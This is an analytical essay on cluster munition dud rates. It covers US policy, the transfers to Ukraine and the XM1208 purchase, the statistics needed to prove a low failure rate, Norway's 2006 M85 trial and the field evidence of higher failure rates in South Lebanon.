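Richard Moyes, a British researcher and campaigner against cluster munitions, has argued that the 1 percent figure was based on what weapons could achieve in tests, not on an assessment of how much harm to civilians was acceptable. The American record mostly supports him. In 2001, 2008 and 2017, officials gave reasons for wanting cluster munitions and for wanting fewer duds, but those reasons don't explain why the limit should be 1 percent rather than 0.5 or 3.

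A limit based on harm would also have to depend on how many bomblets a weapon carries. At exactly 1 percent, an M26 rocket with 644 bomblets leaves an average of 6.4 duds, while a shell with nine bomblets leaves 0.09. The rocket leaves people living at the target with about 70 times as many duds, yet the same limit applies to both weapons. Nor does the limit change with where the weapon lands or how soon clearance teams can reach the site.

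Even if the 1 percent limit came from engineering, it was practical because a manufacturer could write it into a contract and test for it. A limit on civilian injuries would depend on how commanders, farmers and clearance teams behaved over several decades. The army's experience before 1991 also suggests that a somewhat arbitrary limit can work if the buyer enforces it. Nearly all lots of shells met the 5 percent requirement, which had no obvious basis in civilian harm either.

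The military argument is mainly about what armies would do without cluster munitions. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials argued that forces would need more aircraft and guns, spend more on ammunition and rely on massed barrages of ordinary shells and rockets, which would probably destroy more infrastructure. If that is true, a limit too strict to meet could increase the total damage while reducing the number of duds.

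Campaigners dispute the comparison with massed barrages. Herby and Gabelnick (2024) point out in *No, NATO doesn’t need to return to failed cluster munitions* that many more accurate and reliable weapons have become available since cluster munition production peaked in the Cold War. An army that can hit a target with one guided rocket doesn't have to choose between bomblets and a barrage.

American field commanders and military lawyers had made a similar request during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, asking for a version of the M26 rocket with a single warhead. The M26 carried only bomblets, but the army used it to fire back at Iraqi guns because they could outrange most American artillery. Human Rights Watch reports that troops would fire a standard volley of six rockets to destroy a single gun in a civilian neighbourhood, which would leave about 620 duds at a dud rate of 16 percent.

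Their request weakens the case for using bomblets against one gun whose position the army knows. It is less relevant to the targets Shanahan emphasised, such as troops spread over a wide area, for which a single warhead may be a poor substitute. The military case for keeping bomblets is strongest for those targets, but it would support a limit of 0.5 or 2 percent as well as it supports 1 percent.

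### The shells sent to Ukraine

In July 2023, the United States announced that it would give Ukraine 155-millimetre shells containing bomblets. The export limit was still in force, so President Joe Biden overrode it. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) explains that the Foreign Assistance Act allows this if the president decides the aid is vital to American security and notifies Congress. Biden approved at least seven such transfers by October 2024 without disclosing the quantities.

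The Pentagon said that it would send only shells with a dud rate of 2.35 percent or less. Even by its own account, the dud rate could be more than twice what the export law allowed. It did not publish the tests behind the figure, so outsiders could not see how many bomblets the crews had fired, how old the shells were, what ground they landed on or whether the count included every dud. Without the number of bomblets tested, nobody can tell whether the figure is accurate to two decimal places.

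Press reports soon pointed out that the Pentagon had previously rated the same grenades at 14 percent or more. This matches the army's figure from 2000 for the M864, a 155-millimetre shell with 72 bomblets. The expected number of duds per shell is:

- 72 × 0.01 = 0.72 at the 1 percent limit
- 72 × 0.0235 = 1.7 at the Pentagon's 2023 figure
- 72 × 0.14 = 10.1 at the army's 2000 figure

A thousand shells would therefore leave about 1,700 duds or about 10,000, depending on which figure is right. That sixfold difference in the amount of clearance work matters to planners as well as to the political argument.

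The lower figure, 2.35 percent, is plausible. It falls within the range of 2 to 2.8 percent that GAO had estimated 30 years earlier from acceptance tests of similar 155-millimetre shells. Production lots also vary, so the Pentagon could have chosen the better ones. But GAO had warned that its figures came from controlled conditions and might not represent combat, and by 2023 the shells were many years older. Without the test reports, 2.35 percent is best treated as the low end of what to expect in Ukraine.

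Washington's main justification was that Ukraine was running short of ammunition. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Providing Cluster Munitions To Ukraine*, officials described the bomblets as a "bridge" until the United States and its allies could produce more ordinary shells, and said the bomblets would help Ukraine's counteroffensive. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, accepted that duds would endanger civilians but argued that civilians would also be in great danger if Russian troops overran Ukrainian positions.

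Ukraine wanted the weapons to defend its own territory, where its people would have to live with the duds. It assured Washington in writing that it would not fire the shells in urban areas with civilians, and American officials later said it had kept to the restrictions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*. Such restrictions can reduce the number of people near an attack, but they don't change how many bomblets fail, and farmland near the front will eventually need clearing too.

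Russia had already used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023* (2023) records, and Ukrainian forces had used them too. Some of the land would have needed clearance anyway, so the American shells added less harm in those places than they would have on uncontaminated land. But more duds in the same field still mean more work for the clearance team and more chances of an accident.

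Objections came from inside and outside the United States. Senator Tim Kaine and Representative Barbara Lee, both from Biden's party, raised concerns within two days, according to Reuters' *US congressional Democrats raise concerns on cluster bombs for Ukraine* (2023). Miller, Copp and Baldor (2023) pointed out in *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine* that more than two-thirds of NATO members had banned the weapons. Basmaci and Chappell add that the American ambassador to the United Nations had earlier told Russia that cluster munitions "have no place on the battlefield".

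No clearance organisation seems to have published a failure rate for the American shells since then. Calculating one requires knowing the number of bomblets fired at a site, and the United States has not disclosed how many shells it sent. Estimating the number from debris, as King and colleagues did in South Lebanon, is much harder near an active front where both sides have fired cluster munitions.

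Casualty figures can't settle the question either. Mines Action Canada reports at least 927 cluster munition casualties in Ukraine in 2025. Remnants caused only 117 of the casualties recorded worldwide that year, so attacks must have caused at least 810 of those in Ukraine. The figures don't identify whose bomblets caused the rest, and the number of people hurt by duds depends on how many civilians have returned to the land.

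### American policy and purchases in 2026

The 2017 policy was still in force in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). That month, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel and called them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". If Cooper meant this literally, no dud rate would make them acceptable. American policy, however, treats them as legitimate weapons whose main fault is that some bomblets fail to explode.

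Human Rights Watch says American forces last used cluster munitions in 2009, in a strike in Yemen. Israel, the United States or both allegedly used them in Iran in 2026, but the researchers who compile the annual survey of these weapons could not verify the allegations, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

The Pentagon has also started buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 it signed a $210 million deal with Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli government, for a new 155-millimetre shell called the XM1208. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed the deal the following February. The five-year contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million, and the Pentagon had used about a quarter of that, according to HigherGov, a database of government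 contracts.

The XM1208 shell releases nine bomblets, which should explode in the air, each throwing out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. It has several backup fuzes, and its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1 percent. An army spokesman told The Intercept that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's policy, but he did not give a measured dud rate. A photograph of a spent shell suggests that Israel has fired the weapon in Lebanon. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a firm that analyses munitions, said that no public data existed on how often the bomblets fail in real use.

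In March 2026, five members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense about the purchase (Jacobs and Houlahan 2026). Among other things, they asked what the Pentagon believed the dud rate to be and under what conditions it had tested the shell. A useful answer would need both, since the 2.35 percent figure for the shells sent to Ukraine came without the test conditions.

Basmaci and Chappell report that in December 2025 the army began looking for American companies that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. One year's output would contain 270,000 bomblets and would leave about 2,700 duds at a dud rate of 1 percent. At the M85's failure rate in South Lebanon, about 10 percent, it would leave about 27,000. The same number of M864 shells would leave about 51,000 duds at the Pentagon's favourable rate of 2.35 percent.

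So the new shell would probably leave fewer duds than the old one even if its failure rate were well above 1 percent. Most of the reduction comes from carrying nine bomblets instead of 72, and the 1 percent limit doesn't encourage carrying fewer. The reduction also depends on the army firing the new shells instead of the old ones, not in addition to them. Alma Taslidžan of the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion objects that even a 1 percent rate would leave many lethal duds, and that the weapon's effect over a wide area would still endanger civilians during an attack.

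Meanwhile, Ukraine may receive much older bomblets. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that Türkiye had asked for American permission to send Ukraine 47,000 eight-inch shells, 2,524 M26 rockets and 70 missiles. Together they contain more than 10 million bomblets. GAO examined the same types of shells and rockets after the Gulf War, and the American army retired the eight-inch shells in 1994.

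GAO's acceptance-test figures allow a rough estimate of the number of duds. At failure rates of 2.3 to 3.3 percent, the shells would leave 195,000 to 279,000 duds. The rockets would add about 33,000 at 2 percent or 374,000 at 23 percent. The 23 percent rate is too high for the rockets as a group because it comes from tests in extreme cold, but all the rates describe ammunition that was more than 30 years newer. At the export law's 1 percent limit, the shells and rockets together would leave about 101,000 duds.

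The State Department told Congress it was prepared to approve the transfer. According to its notice for the missiles, in the Congressional Record (2026), Türkiye wants to spend its money on modernising other equipment, while Ukraine needs more firepower and already has similar weapons. The notice does not include a dud rate. Human Rights Watch said it was not publicly known whether President Donald Trump had overridden the export limit, as Biden had. Nazli (2026), in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, reported that Congress did not formally object within the 15 days it had to do so. In late August, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said negotiations were continuing.

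## How many trials does it take to prove a low failure rate?

Testing a bomblet destroys it, so a buyer can only test a sample. Even if 100 bomblets all explode, the true failure rate could easily be 1 percent, because at that rate all 100 would work about 37 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, usually 95 percent.

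### Tests without a failure

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which n independent devices would all work only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and when p is small the bottom is close to −p, so:

n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure (299, to be exact). More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, which is why developers of driverless cars need so many test miles to show that serious crashes are rare. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and a 1 percent limit takes 459 trials.

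A test with 95 percent confidence is one that a device with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. King and colleagues instead describe 95 percent confidence as a less than 5 percent probability that the claim is false. The difference matters when most candidates are bad. Suppose a buyer tests 100 designs against a limit of less than 1 percent, and 90 of them fail 1 percent of the time while 10 never fail. All 10 perfect designs pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the designs that pass do not meet the limit.

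### Tests with some failures

When a few devices fail, the calculation has to include every result at least as good as the one observed. The chance of at most s failures among n devices is a binomial sum:

P(at most s failures) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to s

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i devices fail. As before, setting the sum equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound. With 473 bomblets and a true failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of no failures is about 0.9 percent and the chance of exactly one is about 4.1 percent. The total is 5 percent, so 473 trials with one failure are just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

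King and colleagues give the number of trials for several limits:

| Claimed maximum failure rate | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 3 percent | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |

The 0.06 percent row matches the "hazardous dud rate" that Israel Military Industries gave for the M85. Norway's 2006 trial left 9 armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, which was too many to support the company's figure; that would have required no more than one. But the trial didn't refute the figure either, because at a true rate of 0.06 percent, a trial of that size would leave nine or more armed duds about one time in eight.

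Extending a test after a failure lowers the confidence below what the table lists, because the bomblet gets more than one chance to pass. King and colleagues nevertheless advise that if two bomblets fail before the crew reaches 4,992, the crew can continue to 10,491 and, if there are no more failures, still claim a 0.06 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence. If the crew may extend the test after the first failure and again after the second, a bomblet that fails exactly 0.06 percent of the time will pass about 9 percent of the time, not 5. With unlimited extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually.

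The simplest solution is to fix the number of trials in advance. To claim a failure rate below 1 percent, a crew can then accept at most 4 failures in 1,000 trials, 83 in 10,000 or 948 in 100,000. These are observed rates of 0.4, 0.83 and 0.95 percent, so the smaller the test, the further below 1 percent the observed rate must be.

### Norway's 1 percent limit

In July 2004, Norway told a United Nations meeting on weapons that it had set a maximum dud rate of 1 percent for its bomblets, whatever the type of munition, climate or terrain. The government believed its stock already complied. But in autumn 2005, a trial in Norway found a failure rate of 2.3 percent for the British army's M85 bomblets, and tests of Norway's own M85s found a rate of 2.04 percent. According to Human Rights Watch, the defence ministry suspended the use of cluster munitions in May 2006 until it had tested them further.

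The new trial took three weeks that autumn, at a range in the mountains at Hjerkinn. The target was a field of sand and gravel measuring 400 by 600 metres, where acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and position of every explosion. The organisers lost a day because the wind was too noisy for the microphones. The crews fired 192 shells containing M85s, using four or five modules of propellant. With five, the shells left the barrel at 791 metres per second instead of 636 and spun faster.

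The dud counts below come from King and colleagues. The intervals are two-sided exact binomial intervals, calculated as if each bomblet fails independently of the others.

| Propellant charge | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92 percent | 0.70 to 1.19 percent |
| Higher | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47 percent | 1.08 to 1.95 percent |
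| Both | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11 percent | 0.90 to 1.34 percent |

The overall result was too close to the limit to settle the matter. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, 9,408 bomblets would leave 94 duds on average, and 104 or more about one time in six. So the trial proved neither that the M85 exceeded 1 percent on average nor that it met the limit, which would have required no more than 77 duds. Norway tested a second bomblet, the DM1383, at the same time and found a rate slightly below 1 percent, with 45 duds. With so few duds, its observed rate would have had to be below about 0.8 percent to prove compliance.

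The outcome therefore depended on the burden of proof. A government that kept weapons until tests showed they exceeded the limit could have kept the M85 based on the overall figure, but one that required proof of compliance would have had to withdraw both bomblets.

The results at the higher charge are stronger evidence against the M85. If the true failure rate were 1 percent and failures were independent, fewer than one trial in 100 would produce 46 or more duds among 3,136 bomblets. Norway had promised to stay within 1 percent under all conditions, so a good result at the lower charge could not make up for this one. The trial could not have confirmed the promise whatever its results, because all the bomblets fell on the same hard, open ground. In November 2006, Norway extended its suspension until countries agreed on a cluster munitions treaty.

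### Bomblets from the same shell

The intervals in the table are too narrow because the 9,408 bomblets were not independent trials. Bomblets from one shell share a timer setting, a release height and a spin rate. They can also damage each other. The fuze of one M85 sits inside the base of the next, and as the stack comes apart, the edge of the base can scrape across the fuze and jam the part that slides into place to arm it. Some bomblets collide in the air, which can tangle or tear off their ribbons.

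With 49 bomblets per shell and a correlation of ρ between their failures, the variance of the total number of duds is 1 + 48ρ times as large as it would be for independent bomblets. If ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.4, so the trial contains about as much information as 2,800 independent bomblets would, and the interval for the overall rate widens to roughly 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Even a correlation of 0.01 would extend the interval for the higher charge down to about 1 percent, making the case against the M85 borderline. Estimating ρ requires the number of duds from each shell, so a test report should include those numbers along with the total.

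This problem is worst in small tests. Seven M85 shells contain 343 bomblets, more than the 299 needed under the zero-failure rule for a 1 percent limit. Suppose again that one shell in 20 opens badly and leaves 29 percent of its bomblets as duds, but all other bomblets work. The overall failure rate is about 1.5 percent, but 70 percent of seven-shell tests will include no faulty shell and therefore find no duds. If the bomblets failed independently at the same overall rate, fewer than 1 percent of such tests would find no duds.

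Analysts can estimate a correlation within shells from the results, but not the effect of a condition that every shell in a trial shares, such as the type of gun or the surface of the range, because the trial has nothing to compare it with.

### Averages and pooled results

The published failure rate for the M85, 1.11 percent, is an average that depends on how many shells the crews fired at each charge. They fired two at the lower charge for every one at the higher. If they had fired 168 at the lower charge and 24 at the higher, with the same failure rate at each charge, the average would have been 0.99 percent. That would have met Norway's limit, even though the bomblets would have been no more reliable.

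An average is useful if the mix of conditions in the test matches the mix in actual use. A planner who expects to fire a third of the shells at the higher charge can reasonably use 1.11 percent to predict the total number of duds. But that figure understates the danger to people who live where the shells fired at the higher charge land. King and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a maximum failure rate must say whether the weapon has to meet it on average or in every situation.

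British figures for the M85 show the effect of pooling different tests. In April 2003, the defence minister Adam Ingram told Parliament that the shell had a "proven maximum" bomblet failure rate of 2 percent, according to Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record. He added in June, also according to Hansard, that acceptance tests of the latest purchase had confirmed this maximum and that tests in 1994 had given consistent results. The trial in Norway two years later found a failure rate of 2.3 percent.

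That difference doesn't necessarily mean the bomblets had become worse, since a true failure rate of around 2 percent could produce either result. It was a mistake to call the figure a proven maximum, because an observed rate of 2 percent is an estimate, and the upper confidence bound is always higher. The army's requirement didn't guarantee a rate that low either. Its target was a reliability of at least 95 percent, so a shell with a 5 percent failure rate would still have met it.

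In March 2006, the defence ministry combined the 2.3 percent result with 0.74 percent from acceptance tests and told the campaign group Landmine Action that the overall failure rate was 1.9 percent. A simple average would be 1.5 percent, so the ministry must have given the 2.3 percent result about three-quarters of the weight, presumably because that trial used more bomblets. BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007) reports that in April 2007 Ingram gave an average of about 2 percent for all test and acceptance firings over the life of the shell.

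King and colleagues describe the 1.9 percent figure as an example of combining completely different sets of results to get a favourable average. The ministry did weight the less favourable result more heavily, and a lifetime average is legitimate if the label makes clear what it covers. But acceptance tests measure ammunition when the army buys it, while the Norwegian trial measured shells already in service, and a commander about to fire those shells needs the in-service figure. Pooling makes an estimate more precise only when the tests measure the same thing, and a threefold difference between two large samples is a strong sign that they don't.

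### Accepting bad batches and rejecting good ones

A buyer who tests a batch can make two mistakes. Accepting a bad batch harms the soldiers who fire it, the people who live with the duds and whoever pays for clearance. Rejecting a good batch hurts the manufacturer first, though the buyer may later face higher prices or delays.

The 95 percent rule limits only the risk of accepting a bad batch. The table shows how often a batch would pass each of three tests for a 1 percent limit at different true failure rates, assuming that failures are independent.

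| Test | True rate 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.8 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 bomblets, no failures allowed | 74 percent pass | 22 percent | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| 773 bomblets, up to 3 failures | 99 percent pass | 46 percent | 13 percent | 5 percent |
| 10,000 bomblets, up to 83 failures | Practically all pass | Practically all | 66 percent | 5 percent |

All three tests protect the buyer equally well from a batch with a 1 percent failure rate. But the smallest test would reject more than three-quarters of batches with half that failure rate. To have a 95 percent chance of passing it, a manufacturer would need a failure rate of about 0.017 percent, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. With the largest test, a rate of about 0.7 percent would be enough.

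Allowing a few more failures or letting the manufacturer resubmit rejected batches would make the test less harsh, but would also make it easier for bad batches to pass. If a manufacturer can submit the same batch up to ten times, a batch with a 1 percent failure rate has about a 40 percent chance of passing the 299-bomblet test. The Defense Science Board recognised this trade-off when it warned that badly chosen confidence bounds either allow too much error or make weapons prohibitively expensive. Reducing both the risk of accepting bad batches and the risk of rejecting good ones requires testing more devices.

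Batch size hardly affects the number of trials needed, as long as the sample is a small part of the batch. A crew needs 299 successes to support a 1 percent claim whether the batch holds 100,000 bomblets or two million. Large batches therefore cost less to test per device, but each wrong decision affects more devices. The sample must also come from the whole batch because, as the board noted, manufacturing differences make reliability vary within batches as well as between them.

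### When each trial is expensive

Testing thousands of bomblets is affordable because they are cheap and each shell carries many. In *Cluster weapons* (2008), Ove Dullum, who co-wrote the M85 study, puts the price of a typical artillery shell with bomblets at about €3,000. At that price, the seven M85 shells needed for the zero-failure test at 1 percent would cost about €21,000. Testing 10,000 bomblets would take 205 shells and cost about €615,000, not including the range and the search for duds.

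Even with cheap devices, the cost of testing rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the limit, so improving a borderline device is often cheaper than proving that it complies. Suppose the M85's true rate at the lower charge is 0.92 percent. Norway would have to fire about 93,000 bomblets, or 1,900 shells, at a cost of €5.7 million, to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, about 2,000 bomblets would be enough.

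Sensor-fuzed weapons are much harder to test. Each shell usually releases only two submunitions, which search for vehicles and fire at them. Dullum estimates that one submunition costs about €20,000, so testing 299 would cost €6 million and testing 4,992 would cost €100 million. By 2008, manufacturers had made only about 6,500 shells of one type, BONUS, so testing 4,992 of its submunitions would have used up 38 percent of them.

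Combat use fills this gap slowly. Dullum reports that American forces fired 121 shells of a similar type, SADARM, in Iraq in 2003. Each shell carried two submunitions, so even if none had been duds, the record would have shown only that the dud rate was below about 1.2 percent. Backup mechanisms are also hard to test because they operate only when the main fuze fails, and Norway's large trial tested only 35 self-destruct mechanisms.

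Evidence from earlier or similar devices can reduce the number of new trials needed. If an analyst counts 200 successful trials of an almost identical fuze at full value, 99 more successes are enough to support a 1 percent claim. But earlier evidence can also count against a device. If previous tests count as 100 trials with two failures, 299 new successes give an upper bound of about 1.6 percent, which is too high to support the claim.

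The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide how similar the old device is to the new one. A manufacturer has a reason to give favourable results full weight and dismiss unfavourable ones as problems it has since fixed. A buyer can guard against this by settling the weights before the new test begins and checking whether the conclusion still holds when the old evidence is given half the weight.

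Dullum cites a Norwegian document based on firing reports from five decades and several hundred thousand rounds. It gives dud rates of 5 percent for ordinary artillery and mortar shells, 20 percent for one type of 20-millimetre ammunition and 1 percent for hand grenades. All of these have more sophisticated and expensive fuzes than most bomblets do. Dullum concludes that a rate below 1 percent may be too much to expect from the simple fuzes in older American bomblets. The M85 has a more elaborate fuze, so the comparison is weaker evidence against it, but these dud rates are still a good reason to demand a large test before believing a claim of 0.06 percent.

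Engineers can also test components separately and multiply the reliabilities of all the parts to estimate the reliability of the whole weapon. Testing thousands of detonators costs far less than testing thousands of complete weapons. But the estimate will be too optimistic if it leaves out a cause of failure. Separate tests of the M85's detonator and arming mechanism, for example, would miss the damage that bomblets do to each other as they leave the shell.

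For this reason, the Defense Science Board recommended that the armed forces use live tests to check any model or simulation, and that they test munitions in a wider range of realistic conditions. In the Norwegian trial, a model built from the firings at the lower charge would have predicted 29 duds at the higher charge, but there were 46.

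## Why did bomblets fail more often in war than in tests?

The British army fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra, and its commanders assumed that 0.74 percent of the bomblets would fail. At that rate, the 49-bomblet shells would have left about one dud for every three fired. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert, surveyed the area with a Norwegian squadron under British command. He told King and colleagues that he remembered a shell normally leaving two or three duds and sometimes four, or 4 to 8 percent of its load. If that was typical, the British left between 4,000 and 8,000 M85 duds in southern Iraq, rather than about 760.

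People who survey strike sites overestimate the failure rate because they see the shells that left duds and tend to miss those that left none. But this can't explain what Furunes remembered. If the true rate had been 0.74 percent and failures were independent, the shells that left any duds would have left 1.2 each on average, and only about 12 of the 2,098 shells the British fired would have left three or more.

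His account is one person's recollection four years after the war. Staff of the aid group DanChurchAid also reported finding significant numbers of M85s, and Human Rights Watch described a British strike in one district of Basra that left five duds on the roofs of homes. But clearance teams in Iraq kept no systematic records, and King and colleagues treated all of this as anecdotal.

### Working out a failure rate from debris

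The evidence from South Lebanon is better. By October 2007, the clearance coordination centre there had recorded 943 places struck by cluster munitions in the 2006 war. It estimated that about a million bomblets had failed to explode, but the figure would be 400,000 at a failure rate of 10 percent and 1.2 million at 30 percent. Most of the bomblets were older American types, so the overall estimate is a poor guide to how often the M85 failed.

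King and colleagues therefore looked for places where only M85s had landed. Israel had also fired a bomblet with the same body but no self-destruct mechanism, and clearance teams called both M85s. The researchers listed 107 places where either had landed, confirmed 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the surface, then used detectors to search to a depth of 20 centimetres. The team photographed each dud and recorded its position.

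To find the number of bomblets fired, the researchers looked for debris from the shells. After an M85 shell opens, its empty body flies past the bomblets and usually makes a distinct crater. Its base and the metal plate that pushed the bomblets out land among or behind them, though the plate can also glide further ahead. Ribbons and packing material vary in size with the type of bomblet, so they help identify it. Local herders and landowners often knew where duds lay and had marked them with piles of stones.

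The team found six duds in an olive grove around a house, one of two sites near Aytarun. Lebanese soldiers had already removed another 11, whose positions the researchers could establish. The debris included two empty shell bodies and three bases, so the researchers concluded that three shells had opened normally. Three shells carry 147 bomblets, so 17 duds is a failure rate of 11.5 percent. One of the 17 may have come from a fourth shell, which lay unopened 1.5 metres underground. Excluding that dud would lower the rate to 10.9 percent.

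The table shows the results for all six sites. The last column shows roughly how many shells would have left the same number of duds at a 1 percent failure rate. King and colleagues calculated this figure for the three sites without a firm failure rate, and the other three are calculated here in the same way.

| Site | Duds counted | Shells that opened normally | Failure rate | Shells needed at 1 percent |
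|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytarun, stony land | 19 | At most 4 | At least 9.6 percent | 39 |
| Aytarun, olive grove | 17 | 3 | 11.5 percent | 35 |
| Bafliyah, valley | 6 | 1 | 12.2 percent | 12 |
| Bafliyah, grass and olive trees | 6 | Probably no more than 2 | No firm figure | 12 |
| Blida | At least 26 | Unknown | No firm figure | 54 |
| Between Debel and Rshaf | At least 20 | Unknown | No firm figure | 40 |

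### The shells that opened badly

King and colleagues counted only shells that opened normally, which gave the M85 a much lower failure rate. At the three sites with firm figures, eight shells opened normally and left 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7 percent. Adding the three bad shells from the valley at Bafliyah raises the rate to 15.8 percent. Adding the buried shell at Aytarun as well would raise it to about 23 percent if none of that shell's bomblets exploded.

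These higher figures describe what clearance teams faced at the three sites, but they probably overstate how often shells opened badly across South Lebanon. A shell that opens badly leaves many duds, so somebody is likely to report it. One such shell went into the ground beside a block of flats in the village of Deir Qanoun Al Nahr. In June 2007, a Swedish team found three of its bomblets on the road outside and dug up others at various depths along the hole it had made.

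### Can the 10 percent figure be trusted?

King and colleagues concluded that the M85 had a consistent failure rate of around 10 percent in Lebanon. The most serious objection is that every site entered the study because somebody had reported duds there, so the researchers would never have heard of a shell that left none. They acknowledged this, but replied that the clearance centre had assigned the sites by the danger to local people, not the number of duds.

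Their reply is reasonable, and a calculation supports it. If the true failure rate was 1 percent and failures were independent, shells that left at least one dud would have left about 1.3 duds on average, or 2.6 percent of their load. Choosing only sites with duds could therefore make a 1 percent rate look like 2.6 percent, but not like 10 percent. The distortion would be even smaller at sites where several shells landed.

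The calculation is less reassuring if failures came in clusters. Suppose 11 shells in 12 left no duds, and 12 percent of the bomblets in the twelfth failed. The overall rate would be 1 percent, but the researchers would have seen only the bad shells. This seems unlikely at Aytarun, where up to seven shells landed normally at two sites, unless the guns there were firing from a bad batch. Israel's firing records would help settle the question, because researchers could use them to find places where nobody had found duds.

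The researchers could also have undercounted the shells, for instance if people had carried debris away, but only a very large undercount would explain the difference from the tests. For 42 duds to represent a 1 percent failure rate, about 86 shells would have had to open normally at the three sites, instead of the eight they counted. At 2.3 percent, the worst result from any published M85 trial, the number would be 37. If the researchers missed any duds, the true failure rate would be higher than their estimate.

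Eight shells is a small sample, though. If the bomblets failed independently, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 14 percent. With a correlation of 0.05 between bomblets from the same shell, it widens to about 6 to 18 percent. Neither interval allows for errors in choosing the sites or counting the shells.

The three sites without firm figures add some support. At Blida, a clearance team removed 26 duds in two days. At a 1 percent failure rate, that many duds would have required 54 shells, and the researchers saw no sign of so many. The second site at Bafliyah is weaker evidence, because people gave conflicting accounts of what others had already taken away. At another village, Kfar Seer, MAG estimated a much lower rate of 1.5 to 3 percent after a brief visit, but it recommended a full search, "where undoubtedly more items would be found".

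The study's backers had an interest in the result. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was promoting a treaty against cluster munitions, and the campaigner Richard Moyes edited it. But King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Dullum worked for the Norwegian defence laboratory. They also published enough detail about each site for critics to check the arithmetic.

There is strong evidence that M85s at these sites failed several times as often as in tests. The evidence for a single failure rate across every M85 that Israel fired is much weaker, and King and colleagues say they did not set out to calculate one. Chris Clark, who managed the United Nations programme at the clearance centre, made the safer claim that the rate was "most definitely higher than the less than 1% figure" that manufacturers quoted.

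### What the test ranges left out

Soft ground is an obvious reason for bomblets to fail more often in war. An M85 is light and lands at about 40 metres per second, so mud, snow or thick vegetation can cushion it enough to keep the impact trigger from working. The same surface would hardly affect a heavy artillery shell. A bomblet's ribbon can also catch on a branch, leaving the bomblet hanging there fully armed.

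Range tests mostly take place on hard, open ground. The American army's test site in the Sonoran Desert, like Norway's range, has hard ground and few trees, according to The Diplomat's *Harvest of Duds* (2023), whereas bomb disposal experts report significantly higher failure rates in swamps and cultivated fields. Hard, open ground is more practical for testing because somebody has to find every dud afterwards, and digging duds out of mud or snow is slow and dangerous.

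In 1999, Norway tried to test the effect of vegetation by planting spruce trees on the range. No bomblets got caught, and the testers concluded that vegetation made no difference. But one kind of tree was not enough to support a conclusion about vegetation in general. In Lebanon, many bomblets got caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage.

But the ground explains little of the M85's poor performance in Lebanon. Most of the bomblets at the three sites with firm figures fell on stony or hard soil, and King and colleagues considered the conditions generally favourable. They expected more failures on soft or overgrown land.

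Firing conditions may explain more. In Norway's 2006 trial, the failure rate was about 60 percent higher at the higher propellant charge. Dud rates began to rise when shells were spinning faster than about 160 turns per second as they opened. Faster spin throws the bomblets apart more violently, so they are more likely to damage each other's fuzes. King and colleagues estimated how fast the Israeli shell would spin at different charges:

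| Speed leaving the barrel | Estimated spin when the shell opens |
|---|---|
| 650 metres per second | 147 to 162 turns per second |
| 840 metres per second | 185 to 195 turns per second |
| 930 metres per second | 203 to 210 turns per second |

The Norwegian trial reached only 791 metres per second because its guns could not use the strongest charge. Israel has guns with longer barrels that can use it. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges it used in Lebanon, but armies usually fire this long-range type of shell with strong charges. The trial therefore covered only part of the likely conditions. Still, if the failure rate rose by another 60 percent, it would reach only about 2.3 percent, far below 10 percent.

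Tests can account for age and storage more easily, since an army can fire old ammunition from its depots. Norway did this with bomblets that were eight or nine years old. Israel's bomblets dated from 1990, so they were about 16 years old when Israel fired them. A test only shows the effect of ageing up to the day of the test. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze management office, told a Red Cross meeting in 2007 that no test could adequately substitute for actual ageing. King and colleagues nevertheless thought age had probably made little difference in Lebanon, because the ammunition had been kept in good condition.

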